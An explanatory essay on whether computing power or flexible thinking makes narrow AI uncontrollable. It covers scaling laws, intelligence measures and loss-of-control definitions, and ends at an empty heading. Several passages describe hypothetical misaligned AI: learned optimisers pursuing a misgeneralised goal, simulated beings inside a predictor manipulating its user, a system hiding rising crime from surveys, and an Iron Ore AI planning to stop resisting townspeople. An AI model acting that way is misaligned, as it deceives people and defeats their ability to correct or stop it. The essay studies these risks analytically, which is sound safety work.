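# Computing Power or Cognitive Flexibility: What Separates Harmless Narrow AI from AI That Humans Cannot Stop

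## What the question means

In 1997, IBM's Deep Blue, a chess engine (a program that chooses chess moves), beat Garry Kasparov, the world's best player. One of the strongest engines today is Stockfish, a free program that judges positions with a neural network (a function with many adjustable numbers, which a computer tunes on examples). Its developers trained that network on hundreds of billions of chess positions. Release notes for an earlier version describe a testing system that can run on tens of thousands of processor cores. All this effort has made Stockfish better at chess. Version 19 gained up to 44 points over version 18 on the Elo rating scale and won more than three times as many pairs of games as it lost. But the program threatens nobody, and if a user enters an invalid board position, it prints an error message and shuts down.

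The question is what would have to change before a harmless narrow AI became a threat that people could not stop. Some people say that enough computing power and data would make it one. Others say that the system would need to think flexibly in situations nobody had prepared it for. Whether these answers conflict depends on what "flexible" and "cannot stop" mean, and writers on AI use both terms in several senses.

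### Narrow systems, general systems and computing power

Stockfish, a chess engine, is a narrow AI, which means it performs well only in the domain its developers built it for. A domain is the set of situations that a system can represent and act in. A system's action space is the set of outputs it can produce, which for a chess engine is the legal moves. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a survey for governments, defines general-purpose AI as models and systems that can perform a wide variety of tasks. Chatbots that write essays, translate and fix computer code are examples.

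Computing power, or compute, is the number of arithmetic operations used to build and run a system. Developers use training compute while building the system, as a learning procedure adjusts the network's numbers (its parameters). Each later use of the system requires inference compute. A chess engine uses inference compute to look further ahead before it moves. A language model can use it to write out intermediate steps before a final answer, and Bengio and colleagues report particularly large gains from this on hard problems in mathematics, software engineering and science.

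Researchers usually give training compute as a power of ten, so adding one to the exponent means ten times as much work. The figure 10^25 is a one followed by 25 zeros, and each operation is one addition or multiplication of two numbers. A processor that performed 10^15 operations a second would need 10^10 seconds, or more than 300 years, to finish. Ten thousand such processors running constantly would take less than twelve days. The count measures only the amount of computation, not its purpose, and a developer with enough money could spend 10^25 operations on chess alone.

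### Flexibility as a matter of degree

In a 2020 report on AI safety, Richard Ngo distinguished two ways a system can come to do many things well. In the task-based approach, developers optimise the system for each task in turn. He compared this to electricity, which is powerful and general, but engineers still have to design every appliance that uses it. In the generalisation-based approach, the system can take on a new task with little or no training for it because it reuses what it learned from other tasks. In the rest of this discussion, "cognitive flexibility" means that ability.

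Ngo used the job of a chief executive as a test case. Chief executives set strategy, hire people and write speeches, taking into account their own company's history and rivals. There are too few of them to supply the training data that a task-based system needs, and their circumstances are too complex to simulate. Ngo therefore expected AI to learn such jobs as humans do, by generalising from very different tasks that have plenty of data.

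He treated the two approaches as ends of a spectrum, since people can choose where to draw the line between tasks. For example, DeepMind's game-playing program AlphaZero trained against itself and then faced humans, who play differently. One could call that a single task, or two tasks with a small amount of generalisation between them.

Ngo later described three angles on generality to Filan in a 2022 interview, *First Principles of AGI Safety with Richard Ngo*. A general system might cope with a wide range of environments, learn a task from a couple of demonstrations, or act coherently over weeks and months. He thought these abilities are connected, because a system in a narrow domain can rely on memorised rules of thumb, while each of the harder conditions forces it to "get more out of less". He also admitted that nobody yet understands in mechanistic detail how general intelligence works.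 Flexibility as defined above does not include acting coherently for months, and this difference will matter because a system might answer questions on any subject without ever pursuing a goal.

Chollet (2019) gives a finer scale in *On the Measure of Intelligence*. The lowest level contains programs that face no uncertainty, such as one that plays noughts and crosses by checking every possibility. The next is local generalisation, which means handling new examples of a familiar task, such as telling cats from dogs in unseen photographs. Broad generalisation, which he also calls flexibility, covers a whole category of tasks, including situations the system's makers could not foresee. His example is a robot that can make coffee in an unfamiliar kitchen. Extreme generalisation extends to entirely new tasks that share only abstract features with earlier ones. A chess engine is near the bottom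 of this scale because it handles new positions only within the same game.

### Two measures of intelligence

The most cited attempt to put a number on general ability is that of Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*. They imagine an agent, meaning anything that chooses actions, and an environment that responds to each action with an observation and a reward. Chess is one such environment, and so is a coin-guessing game. The agent's score is

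Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ)

where π is the agent and the sum runs over every environment μ that a computer could simulate. V is the total reward that the agent can expect to collect in that environment, and Legg and Hutter cap it at 1. K is the length, in bits, of the shortest program that describes the environment. Each extra bit halves the environment's weight, so simple environments count for most. Their reason is Occam's razor, the principle that one should prefer the simplest hypothesis that fits the data.

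A perfect chess player would score very low on this measure. If the shortest program for chess and an opponent took 1,000 bits, to use an illustrative figure, chess would have a weight of 2^−1000, or about 10^−301, and flawless play could add no more than that to the player's score. The player does badly in every other environment. For example, an environment that rewards the agent whenever it alternates between "up" and "down" takes a very short program to describe, so it weighs far more than chess, but a chess engine would miss the pattern.

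Legg and Hutter rank Deep Blue below a crude learner that keeps a table of its past observations, actions and rewards. The learner picks the action that looks best nine times in ten and otherwise acts at random. It finds something to exploit in almost every environment. Their measure sums an agent's performance across environments, and more compute would slightly raise only Deep Blue's chess term, which is already near its maximum.

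Nobody can calculate the score exactly, because no program can compute K for every environment. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) supports judging performance across many environments but rejects the weighting's appeal to Occam's razor. Changing the weighting would barely help the chess player, because under any weighting that spreads across many environments, a specialist that fails elsewhere can score at most the weight of its own speciality.

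Chollet objects to measuring skill in the first place. Developers can buy skill at a known task, he argues, either by building the answer in or by supplying unlimited training data, and neither purchase need make the system any better at the next task. He therefore defines intelligence as efficiency in acquiring new skills. Stripped of its averaging, his formula gives a system, for each task,

value of the task × skill reached × generalisation difficulty ÷ (prior knowledge + experience)

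Prior knowledge is the share of the solution already in the system before training. Experience is the relevant new information the system takes in during training. Generalisation difficulty runs from 0 to 1 and measures how far the simplest program that performs perfectly in training falls short of what the real test requires, after allowing for what the system started with.

Chollet gives a small example of such a shortfall. A learner sees two points on a line, −0.75 labeled "false" and 0.15 labeled "true". The rule "true if above zero" fits both but fails on the next point, −0.1, which is also "true". A program that stored the first two points and copied the label of the nearest one would have got it right.

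In an invented example, two learners with prior knowledge of 0.1 reach equal skill on a task of difficulty 0.5. The quick one needs 0.4 units of experience and scores 0.5 ÷ (0.1 + 0.4) = 1. The slow one needs 4.9 and scores 0.5 ÷ (0.1 + 4.9) = 0.1. (Experience can exceed 1 because the formula counts relevant information again if the learner failed to absorb it before.) Deep Blue scores close to zero because its engineers built in the solution from the start, leaving it nothing to generalise. Chollet also built a set of visual puzzles, ARC, to test for this kind of efficiency.

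The two definitions treat resources differently. Legg and Hutter call it "superfluous, or wrong" to write resource limits into the meaning of intelligence. They point out that if a rat could learn and solve problems as well as a person, nobody would rate it more intelligent for having a smaller brain. Their measure favours agents that learn quickly from data, since slow learners miss rewards, but it has no term for the resources an agent uses, whereas Chollet's formula divides by them.

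Chollet's definition, however, measures efficiency in terms of information. Neither formula includes compute, which he lists with time, energy and risk as possible additions. A system that used 10^25 operations to learn a new game from five examples would get exactly the same score as one that did it with a millionth as many. So a person can accept his definition and still believe that developers will achieve flexibility through compute.

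He may not have captured all of intelligence. *On a measure of intelligence* (2024), written as a dialogue, expresses doubt that the broad everyday notion reduces to efficient skill acquisition, but accepts that such efficiency is one manifestation of it. That is probably enough for a question about flexibility.

### What "cannot stop" means

A threat of this kind is usually called loss of control, meaning that an AI system acts against people's wishes and they can neither correct it nor shut it down. *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025) compares two official definitions. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose models describes humans losing the ability to reliably direct, modify or shut down a model. The 2025 edition of the International AI Safety Report is stricter, requiring that one or more general-purpose systems operate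 outside anyone's control with no clear path to regaining it. According to ASIS's *2026 international safety report*, a summary for security professionals, the newer edition allows for cases in which people could regain control by making major sacrifices.

*The Loss of Control Playbook* (Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues, 2025) places scenarios on two axes, the severity and extent of the harm and the difficulty of interrupting the event. It divides them into three bands, with boundaries it describes as inexact. "Deviation" covers harm or inconvenience that people can contain fairly easily; a coding assistant that wipes a company's files would be a plausible case. "Bounded" loss of control does great damage, and people can contain it only with difficulty and perhaps at great cost. "Strict" loss of control is permanent and as severe as possible, with human extinction as the example.

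Only the strict band matches the phrase "a threat that humans cannot stop". Even a disaster that kills many people belongs in the bounded band if engineers then regain control. The two axes can also vary independently, since a self-copying nuisance program might be impossible to eradicate and do hardly any harm. Misuse, where people use an AI system to do harm, is a separate case because the system is doing what somebody wants.

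Some definitions of loss of control cover only "general-purpose" systems, which rules out narrow systems in advance, whatever they do. Stix and colleagues found that definitions also differ on how intelligent the system must be. Some writers require superintelligence, while the computer scientist Stuart Russell requires only a "sufficiently capable machine". The definition at the start of this discussion of control, based on correction and shutdown, leaves both questions open. Loss of control in this sense is still largely hypothetical. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026), a review from October, found only weak plausibility for such scenarios so far, but recommended continued monitoring of the abilities that could enable them.

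### Three questions in one

People who say that "compute is what matters" may mean that a big enough chess engine would become dangerous while remaining a chess engine, or that compute is what makes AI systems flexible. Only the first claim contradicts the view that AI must be flexible to be dangerous.

One question is whether scale alone makes a narrow system dangerous. Scaling means adding compute, data and parameters while keeping the method much the same. At least in chess, this does not seem to make a system dangerous, because Stockfish with a thousand times as many processors would choose better moves from the same list of legal ones.

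Unlike the chess engine, language models suggest that scale can produce flexibility. OpenAI trained GPT-2 to predict the next word in a text, and the model then achieved record results on several other language tasks without any training specific to them. GPT-3, a much larger model of nearly the same design, could do more. Someone can consistently hold that scale produces flexibility in the language model but not in the chess engine, but they then have to explain what the difference in training material contributed.

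An AI tool that only models biological molecules has no flexibility, but it could plausibly contribute to mass harm. BISI's *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a British institute's summary of the international report, puts the share of high-performing biological tools with potential for misuse at 23%. That figure reflects what the tools could help someone do, not harm done. It is much less clear whether such a tool could itself ever be impossible to stop, since a person would have to choose the target, make the substance and release it, and other people might stop that person first.

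## The case that computing power is the main ingredient

People who think computing power matters most make one of two arguments. Some expect scale to produce flexibility, so that enough compute and data will make the right kind of system general. Others argue that a powerful enough search through possible designs or plans can find something dangerous that nobody asked for, even if the search procedure is simple and understands nothing.

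### The Bitter Lesson

In *The Bitter Lesson*, Rich Sutton (2019) looked back over 70 years of AI research and concluded that general methods win in the long run if, like search and learning, they can use more computation. Sutton helped to found reinforcement learning, the branch of AI in which systems learn from rewards. He argues that the price of computation keeps falling exponentially, but researchers tend to work as if their supply were fixed, in which case the only way to improve a system is to build human knowledge into it. Soon after a typical project ends, far more computation is available, and methods that can use it overtake the hand-crafted ones.

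Sutton uses chess as an example. Most computer-chess researchers had tried to capture human understanding of the game, and he recalls their dismay when Deep Blue beat Kasparov by massive, deep search on special hardware. He tells similar stories about Go, speech recognition and computer vision.

All these stories are about which method wins at a given task. Deep Blue won at chess but could still only play chess, so its victory is evidence that more compute increases skill, but little evidence that it increases flexibility. For compute to increase flexibility, there would have to be a task that a system can keep improving at only by developing broader abilities. Many researchers think predicting text is such a task.

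### What ten times the compute buys

A language model learns by predicting the next token, which is a word or part of a word. Researchers usually measure its errors with cross-entropy loss. If the model gave probability p to the token that came next, its loss on that token is −ln p, and the overall loss is the average over a long text. A loss of 3 means the model typically gave the right token a probability of about 5%, because e^−3 is about 0.05.

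Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, trained many Transformers, the type of network behind modern language models. The smallest had 768 parameters and the largest 1.5 billion. With plenty of data and the best model size for each budget, the loss followed a power law:

L(C) = (C₀ / C)^0.050

Here C is the training compute and C₀ is a constant that the researchers fitted to their results. Ten times the compute multiplies the loss by 10^−0.05, or 0.89, which is a cut of about 11%. The constant cancels out, so the cut is the same wherever one starts. For a model that starts with a loss of 3, the formula gives:

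| Compute multiplied by | Loss | Typical probability given to the right token |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.00 | 5% |
| 10 | 2.67 | 7% |
| 1,000 | 2.12 | 12% |
| 1,000,000 | 1.50 | 22% |

Halving the loss therefore takes about a million times the compute. The returns diminish steeply but predictably, so a developer can estimate how much a larger budget will reduce the loss before spending it.

Design details mattered much less than size. At a similar number of parameters, a network with six layers came within 3% of the loss of one with 48. Kaplan and colleagues also found that larger models needed fewer examples to reach the same loss, so scale provided some of the data efficiency that counts towards intelligence under Chollet's definition. When they tested the models on books and Wikipedia, which differed from the web pages used in training, the loss was higher by a roughly constant amount but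 fell along with the loss on the web pages. This is generalisation, but only the local kind, because the task was still to predict text.

The trend cannot continue forever, because language is partly unpredictable. Kaplan and colleagues calculated that their equations would contradict each other at around 10^24 operations, give or take a factor of ten. Beyond that point, the compute law predicts a lower loss than is possible under the data law. *Scaling Laws for Linear Complexity Language Models* (2024) describes how later researchers added a constant to the formula to represent the loss that no model can remove. Extra compute then reduces only the loss above that constant.

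Nobody can fully explain why the law holds. Kaplan and colleagues called the relations with model size and compute "especially mysterious", and *What Scales in Cross-Entropy Scaling Law?* (2025) still described the cause as unclear. Without a theory, researchers can't be sure where the law will stop working.

### Why predicting text might require broad skill

The essayist Gwern (2020) argued in *The Scaling Hypothesis* that lowering a model's loss can make it more flexible. He was responding to GPT-3, which had 175 billion parameters, 117 times as many as GPT-2. OpenAI had trained GPT-3 only to predict the next token, but it could often do arithmetic, translate or unscramble anagrams when users put a few examples of the task in the prompt. Picking up a task from a few examples is close to what "cognitive flexibility" means here.

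Gwern's strong scaling hypothesis is that once researchers have a network design that scales, they can simply train larger and larger versions, and more sophisticated behaviour will appear because it is the easiest way to do well on all the data. Under a weaker version, which he attributes to the AI company DeepMind, researchers still have to discover the right algorithms piece by piece, and compute helps them find and then enlarge those algorithms.

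Gwern's argument starts from the errors a language model still makes after the easy gains. He measures loss in bits per character. A program that guesses characters at random needs 8 bits, and one that knows how common each letter is needs about 5. Learning to spell brings the figure down to 3 or 4. At around 2 bits the sentences start to make sense, and somewhere between 1 and 2 they sound human for a few lines. He estimates that people manage about 0.7. The errors that still separate such a model from people include predicting that ice cream will melt in a freezer and forgetting that a character has died. A model can't remove these errors by counting which words tend to appear together, so Gwern concludes that it has to capture some of the causes and logic behind the text.

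Gwern also suggests how training could produce general rules. There are a million ordered pairs of numbers from 0 to 999, so a network that memorised their sums would need a million entries, while the rule for adding and carrying stays the same size. Memorising takes less storage when the training data contain only a few sums, but the rule takes less when there are enough of them. He thinks that, for the same reason, training on many slightly different tasks favours a general procedure for picking up new ones. Experiments with video games are consistent with this. Agents that trained on hundreds of levels learned each one separately and got worse at others, while agents that trained on thousands began to cope with levels they had never seen.

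This suggests why scale might produce flexibility in a language model but not in a chess engine. However many positions Stockfish trains on, it is learning to solve one problem, while a model trained on internet text is learning to solve many. If Gwern is right, compute makes a system flexible only when the training material is too varied for memorising to work well.

Gwern had doubts about his own argument. Even if a perfect predictor of human writing would have to understand a lot, this doesn't show that any real model will get close to perfect. Training might need more text than exists, or the model might use up its capacity on surface facts. He also knew of nobody who had predicted, with numbers, that GPT-3's abilities would appear at its size. Two years later, in *Scaling Hypothesis Revisited*, he judged that the hypothesis had held up.

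### Is lower loss the same as ability?

A critic can accept the power law and still deny that it has much to do with intelligence. Loss is an average over every token, and most tokens are easy. In Gwern's own example, a model that guesses "he" or "she" at random after a woman's name makes a mistake that any reader would notice, yet fixing it lowers the average loss by less than 0.02 bits per character. A model could lower the loss as much by memorising some football results.

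Kaplan and colleagues themselves said that researchers should check whether lower loss leads to better performance on useful tasks. But they also warned that a smooth average can conceal large changes in ability. They compared this to economic growth, whose smooth curve does not show which inventions contributed to it.

A sceptical essay, *larger language models may disappoint you*, took the objection further. It predicted that bigger models would write text that sounded more like the product of reasoning, but would not be smart in any way that GPT-3, or even GPT-2, wasn't.

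*Extrapolating GPT-N performance* tested the link between loss and ability more directly. It plotted the GPT-3 models' scores on 11 categories of task against their loss, fitted a trend, and used Kaplan's law to extend it to larger models. It used loss because OpenAI had trained all the models on the same 300 billion tokens, which was not the most efficient use of compute, so model size alone would have been misleading. A fit like this can show that loss and ability moved together in one family of models, without guaranteeing that they will keep doing so.

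Gwern wrote that GPT-3 had halved GPT-2's loss, but he seems to have compared figures in different units. His figure for GPT-2, about 3.3, uses base-2 logarithms, while his 1.73 for GPT-3 uses natural logarithms. In natural logarithms GPT-2's figure is about 2.3, so the loss fell by closer to a quarter. The jump in ability therefore came with a smaller drop in loss than he reported, which makes loss look like an even rougher guide to what a model can do.

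The sceptical forecast has not held up. Later language models made large gains in mathematics, science and software engineering, as Bengio and colleagues describe. There is a separate dispute over how much of those gains came from compute and how much from better methods. Even if they came entirely from compute, flexibility alone does not make a system dangerous.

### Searches that find more than anyone asked for

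The argument from search is directly about danger. An early version appears in a 1997 mailing-list thread, *Re: Genius dogs*, which quotes the philosopher Nick Bostrom. He thought it plausible that a learning rule short enough to fit on the back of an envelope could reach superintelligence, given enough hardware and unlimited interaction with the world. Another member of the list replied that such a rule already existed and had produced living things and immune systems: try many things, keep what worked best, and repeat.

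Bostrom returned to the subject in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, where he discussed "tool AI", meaning software that isn't designed to pursue goals. Defenders of the idea give the example of a route planner, which scores possible routes and displays the best one but has no goal that tricking the driver would serve.

Bostrom worries about tools for much harder problems, where programmers can't write out the steps to a solution. They would have to give the software a test of success and let it search for something that passes. A weak search would find only the kinds of solutions they had in mind, but a stronger one could find solutions they never imagined. If their test leaves out something they care about, the top-scoring solution could be harmful, and a user might carry it out without understanding it. Bostrom also thought that trouble could start before the search finished, because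 a sophisticated search has to plan how to use its own time and resources, and the best plan might include acquiring more computers. *From Superinelligence*, a reader's notes on the book, describes this as agent-like behaviour that arises unintentionally from powerful internal search and planning.

A real experiment illustrates the first of these worries on a tiny scale. The researchers Bird and Layzell used an evolutionary algorithm, which makes random changes to a design and keeps the best versions, to produce a circuit that generates a regular oscillating signal. *Animals vs Robots*, from How We Get To Next, recounts that the algorithm produced a radio instead. The circuit picked up and amplified signals from nearby computers, which passed the researchers' test.

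The algorithm wasn't flexible at all, yet it found a solution its makers hadn't thought of. This was possible because they tested each design on a physical circuit board, which can receive radio waves. Stockfish searches only legal chess moves, and nothing in that space is equivalent to the nearby computers. So a large amount of search isn't enough to make a program dangerous. The space it searches also has to contain something dangerous, and someone or something has to put the result into effect.

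Natural selection is a search with no understanding or plan. It favours whatever reproduces, yet over billions of years it produced human beings, who think flexibly and have goals of their own. This shows that a simple process with enough trials can produce general intelligence, but not how much compute a developer would need to do the same. Blind search is hopeless, because every extra bit doubles the number of candidates, and there are about 10^301 programs of 1,000 bits. Evolution avoided this problem by building on small improvements, and better thinking sometimes helped organisms reproduce, whereas a chess program is rewarded only for thinking about chess.

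### Learned optimisers

Modern AI training is also a search. A procedure called gradient descent adjusts a network's parameters a little at a time in the direction that improves its score. In *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues (2019) asked when such a search would find a network that itself runs a search.

Hubinger and colleagues call a system an optimiser if it searches through possible outputs or plans for ones that score well on an objective represented inside it. A bottle cap keeps water in the bottle, but it isn't an optimiser, because its designer did the optimising. Most organisms are like the bottle cap. A plant follows routines that natural selection tuned, but a human can work out what to do in a situation that none of their ancestors ever met. Hubinger and colleagues think a neural network could likewise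 come to run its own search, and they call such a network a "mesa-optimizer", or learned optimiser.

The danger is that an AI's objective may differ from the one used in training. Suppose an agent learns to find the door in a maze, and all the doors in training happen to be red. It may have learned to reach doors or to reach red things, and either would have scored perfectly in training. In a new maze with blue doors and red furniture, an agent that learned to reach red things will navigate skilfully to the furniture. Similarly, people who decide not to have children are putting their own aims ahead of reproduction, the "objective" for which evolution shaped their brains.

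Hubinger and colleagues give a simple model of when training would favour an internal search. They measure optimisation in bits, where one bit halves the number of candidates. Training supplies P bits in total, roughly in proportion to the number of training steps, and the environment contains N situations that each need completely different behaviour. Bits that training spends on tuning the network's behaviour directly have to be spread over all N situations. Alternatively, training can spend f(x) bits on building an internal search, which then supplies x bits in whatever situation comes up. The best choice is the x that maximises

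(P − f(x)) / N + x

Suppose P is 1,000 and each bit of internal search takes 10 bits to build. If there is only one situation, direct tuning supplies 1,000 bits and an internal search at most 100. If there are 1,000 situations, tuning supplies only one bit for each, while an internal search still supplies up to 100.

With these figures, an internal search becomes worthwhile at 10 situations, whatever the value of P. Beyond that point extra training makes the search stronger, but no amount of training on a handful of situations makes it worthwhile. (Compute matters more if an internal search needs a lot of training before it works at all, because a short training run couldn't provide enough.) Hubinger and colleagues call this a toy model that makes questionable assumptions. Still, like Gwern's argument about memorising sums, it gives variety a role that compute can't fill.

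They mention other influences too. A larger network can represent more algorithms, including ones that search. A preference for compact solutions can favour general methods. The turn-by-turn route through one long maze takes more space to store than a method for solving any maze, so training on a single maze might produce a general maze solver. But training that penalises slow networks favours ready-made rules of thumb.

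Some of this applies to chess, which has enough variety. Hubinger and colleagues thought that a plain network that played chess well would plausibly have to learn something like a search through future moves. The network would then be a learned optimiser, but its objective would be about chess positions. Hubinger and colleagues were particularly concerned with objectives and search procedures that generalise to the real world.

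The argument also assumes that gradient descent can reach such a network through small steps that each improve the score. This might not hold, because half of a search algorithm may be useless. Hubinger and colleagues offered theoretical considerations rather than demonstrations. They wrote in 2019 that the systems of the time did not produce dangerous learned optimisers, and that nobody knew whether later ones would.

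### A predictor with unlimited compute

Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, extended the argument from search by asking what would happen if compute were unlimited. He considered an idealised predictor known as Solomonoff induction. It runs every possible program, keeps those whose output matches the data so far, and combines their predictions of what comes next. Each extra bit of length halves a program's weight, so simpler programs count for more, and Legg and Hutter's measure of intelligence favours simplicity in the same way. The predictor has one narrow task and no goals, so it looks as harmless as a chess engine.

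Mark Xu (2020), in *The Solomonoff Prior is Malign*, explains why it might not be. Some of the programs simulate entire universes, because simple laws can produce complex behavior. The Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch on and off according to a few rules, is an example. Given enough time, some of the simulated universes will contain intelligent beings with preferences. These beings might realize that someone elsewhere is using the predictor to make important decisions. They could then make part of their universe output the same data the predictor's user has been seeing, so that the program containing them would keep matching the data and keep its vote. At a crucial moment, they could change the output to influence what the user does.

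The argument depends on how much weight the program containing the beings would have. A straightforward program for predicting a camera's images has to specify the laws of physics and the camera's location in the universe, which could take many bits. The beings can work out which data are worth imitating, so the program containing them may be shorter. If it were ten bits shorter, for example, it would have 1,024 times the weight of the straightforward one.

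Whether this would happen is disputed even in the idealised case. *am i confused about the malign universal prior argument* points out that no program can compute the predictor's output exactly. The simulated beings are themselves inside programs, so they couldn't run the predictor exactly or exactly simulate somebody else using it. Cole Wyeth (2025), in *Changing my mind about Christiano's malign prior argument*, came to give the argument some credence, though with many reservations. The predictor has no built-in expectation that it is running on a computer inside the world it predicts, and he thinks this mistake could leave it open to manipulation. amdemski's index, *malign prior arguments*, lists contributions to the debate from 2018 to 2025, including one that accepts the conclusion but calls it "not a big deal" in its title.

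The argument applies to real systems only by analogy, because nobody can build the predictor and gradient descent on a finite network doesn't run every program. Even if the argument is right, the simulated beings do the manipulating, and they are flexible reasoners with goals. Evolution's dangerous product was also a species that could think. Bird and Layzell's radio involved no flexible reasoning, and it was harmless. So the strongest examples from search support the claim that scale can produce flexible agents, but they are much weaker evidence that a system could become unstoppable without any flexibility.

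### Toasters, news feeds and A/B tests

In 2021 Ngo and Christiano discussed less exotic systems. Christiano had earlier described a future in which people gradually lose influence to AI systems that are very good at pursuing easily measured goals, such as profit or low reported crime. Ngo took this to be a story about narrow systems and doubted they could do so much damage. A narrow system might learn to reduce reported crime a little. But to keep the figures low for years while crime got worse, it would have to stop surveys and studies from revealing the truth and overcome people who objected. Ngo thought this would take reasoning about as general as a human's.

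Christiano answered that he was worried about any machinery that can steer the future, and hadn't meant to say anything about narrowness. If people wanted to call all such machinery "agents", he would agree that non-agents were not a concern.

Ngo then asked about Facebook's news feed, which in his view pushed society towards political polarisation without being an agent. Christiano replied that the feed steers the world towards polarisation in about the same sense that a toaster steers it towards toast. The feed selects posts for their immediate effects, and polarisation is a side effect. A better feed would not be better at polarising people, because nothing in it selects for that result. It would be different if the feed chose posts for their long-term effect on politics.

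He thought A/B testing was closer to the worrying kind. In an A/B test, a company shows two versions of a page to different groups of users and keeps the one that does better on some measure, such as sales. Scaling this up means testing more changes on more people and judging them by their effects over longer periods. Unlike a better toaster, a scaled-up A/B test would change the world to improve whatever the company was measuring, including in ways nobody there had thought of.

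Time is a practical obstacle. A company that judges each change after a week can run 52 rounds of tests in a year, but if it judges changes by their effects after ten years, it gets one round per decade. Trial and error is useless at that speed, so the system would have to predict distant effects from what it had learned about nearer ones. Christiano found this plausible. He argued that if training could cover tasks lasting from a second to a month, it would span about six powers of ten, and going from a month to two years would add only about one more. Ngo replied that longer tasks are often different tasks, since reducing reported crime over the next ten minutes has almost nothing in common with reducing it over a year. Christiano considered this an open empirical question, but he agreed that systems like scaled-up A/B tests could steer the very long-term future only once they had some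 ability to generalise.

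## The case that flexible thinking is the main ingredient

Christiano's scaled-up A/B test would need some ability to generalise before it could steer the distant future. People who think flexibility matters most would say that any AI system would also need this ability before it could defeat human attempts to stop it, because people can respond in ways nobody prepared the system for.

Supporters of the flexibility view don't have to deny that compute produces flexibility. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue in their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* that superintelligent AI would probably kill everybody. But on one page of its online supplement, *Isn't ChatGPT already a general intelligence?*, they leave open whether chatbots need only a little more scale to become fully general or lack some important component. Supporters of the flexibility view do need a reason to think that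 a narrow system will stay narrow, or that it will be harmless for as long as it does.

### Maps and destinations

One such reason comes from the philosophy of action. In *Artificial superintelligence and its limits*, Jebari and Lundborg (2019) argue that AlphaZero cannot turn itself into a general agent, however good it becomes at chess. They are responding to Bostrom's suggestion that agent-like behaviour could emerge spontaneously from a powerful search. They also doubt that researchers will build a general agent while believing it to be a narrow one, but they don't defend that opinion.

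Jebari and Lundborg start from the belief–desire model, which philosophers often trace to David Hume. An agent acts because it has beliefs about how the world is and desires about how it should be. More accurate beliefs help an agent satisfy its desires, but they can't supply those desires. The agent doesn't need to be conscious. Jebari and Lundborg attribute beliefs and desires to anything whose behaviour people can predict by doing so, and they count a thermostat as a very specialised agent.

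On this account, a desire is a disposition to take whatever actions the agent believes are likely to bring something about. A desire is "productive" to the extent that it can direct behaviour in many different situations, which it usually does by combining with beliefs to produce new desires. A hungry rabbit that sees salad comes to want it. AlphaZero's desire to arrange the pieces on a digital board into a winning position can produce a desire to move a pawn from d2 to d3, but no desire unrelated to the board. If AlphaZero had the broader desire to win chess matches, and knew enough about the world, it would try to persuade people to play. In this sense a cat, though not superintelligent at anything, is a far more general agent than AlphaZero.

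The crucial step in the argument is Jebari and Lundborg's conclusion that an agent can derive new desires only from those it already has. Someone who believes it is raining can check by looking out of the window, and correct the belief if it is wrong, but looking can't make them want rain unless they already want something that rain would help with. A desire confined to chess can therefore produce only narrower desires about chess. Wanting to move the pawn can't lead to wanting to win the game, let alone to wanting to make paper clips.

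One objection concerns a hypothetical machine called Iron Ore AI. It has a desire to produce pig iron from iron ore but few beliefs and little intelligence, so its makers take it for a narrow system. It then learns that being more intelligent would help it make iron more effectively, so it improves itself. Eventually it discovers that there is ore under towns, that removing the towns is the best way to reach it, and that the residents would resist. It starts planning how to stop them.

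Jebari and Lundborg agree that building such a machine would be reckless, but they argue that its desire was productive all along, so it was already a general agent and has only become more intelligent. They think nobody is likely to build one by mistake, because real machines follow much narrower instructions than people imagine. A robot vacuum cleaner, for example, has something more like an instruction to change direction when it bumps into an object than a desire for a clean room.

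With this answer, the conclusion still holds but is much less useful. While Iron Ore AI is still unintelligent, its makers can't tell it apart from a narrow machine, and Jebari and Lundborg give them no test for doing so. If the only way to find out is to make the machine more intelligent and see what happens, nobody can rely on the argument for reassurance about a particular system beforehand.

Another of Jebari and Lundborg's examples has a similar weakness. In a simple computer game, a program earns points when its character saves sheep, and a wolf can kill the character. The physicist Max Tegmark described the program as learning to preserve its life. They reply that it has only learned which sequence of moves scores well and wouldn't avoid a different predator. That may be true of a program that trained on a single maze. But the agents that trained on thousands of video game levels began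 to cope with new ones, so a learned aim seems to extend further when the training is more varied.

In his reply to the published version of the paper, Richard Ngo first objected that it misquotes Legg and Hutter by adding the word "its", so that their definition of intelligence measures how well an agent achieves *its* goals across many environments. In Legg and Hutter's formula the environment sets the rewards, so an intelligent agent has to be good at pursuing whatever goals it meets. The extra word makes it possible to call AlphaZero superintelligent "with regards to" chess. Ngo pointed out that a rock would then be superintelligent too, if its goal were to behave like a rock. He was right about the misquotation, but the argument about desires doesn't depend on the definition, since the 2019 preprint reaches the same conclusion without quoting Legg and Hutter.

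Ngo's more serious objection was that if desires come only from earlier desires, no system could acquire its first one. He said a desire can arise either when an agent realises that something would serve a desire it already has, or when an outside process changes the agent. For example, before a network is trained to play the video game StarCraft, it has random parameters and no desires. Training then adjusts those parameters until the network plays to win.

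Jebari and Lundborg have a partial answer, because they allow that desires can come from an outside influence such as a programmer or natural selection. The abstract of the version published in 2020 also limits their claim to changes that a non-general agent makes through self-improvement. But training is also an outside influence, and developers use it to make almost all modern AI systems. Ngo added that one can define the "agent" as the network alone or as the network plus its training procedure. If the agent includes the training procedure, a system without general agency can develop general agency from within. Otherwise, general agency comes from outside, as it did when natural selection produced humans. The resulting machine is the same either way, and its developers may not have intended it.

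Jebari and Lundborg say that computer equivalents of natural selection are slow and inefficient unless researchers guide them. This gives little reassurance about gradient descent, because it doesn't rely on random changes and researchers guide it all the time.

Jebari and Lundborg's own definition raises a further problem. If AlphaZero were disposed to take *whatever* actions it believed would lead to a winning position, then giving it true beliefs about power cables, and a way to move them, should change what it does. It ignores power cables because it has no beliefs about them and can't touch them. Jebari and Lundborg attribute this limit to AlphaZero's desire, but one could just as well attribute it to the program's beliefs and action space.

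The argument still supports a narrower claim. A chess engine whose parameters no longer change won't acquire new goals by examining more positions, so extra inference compute can't make it general. Knowing about the world also doesn't automatically give a system goals in it. But the argument doesn't rule out that training on varied material could produce a learned optimiser with goals that reach well beyond a single game.

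### Why a chess engine is safe

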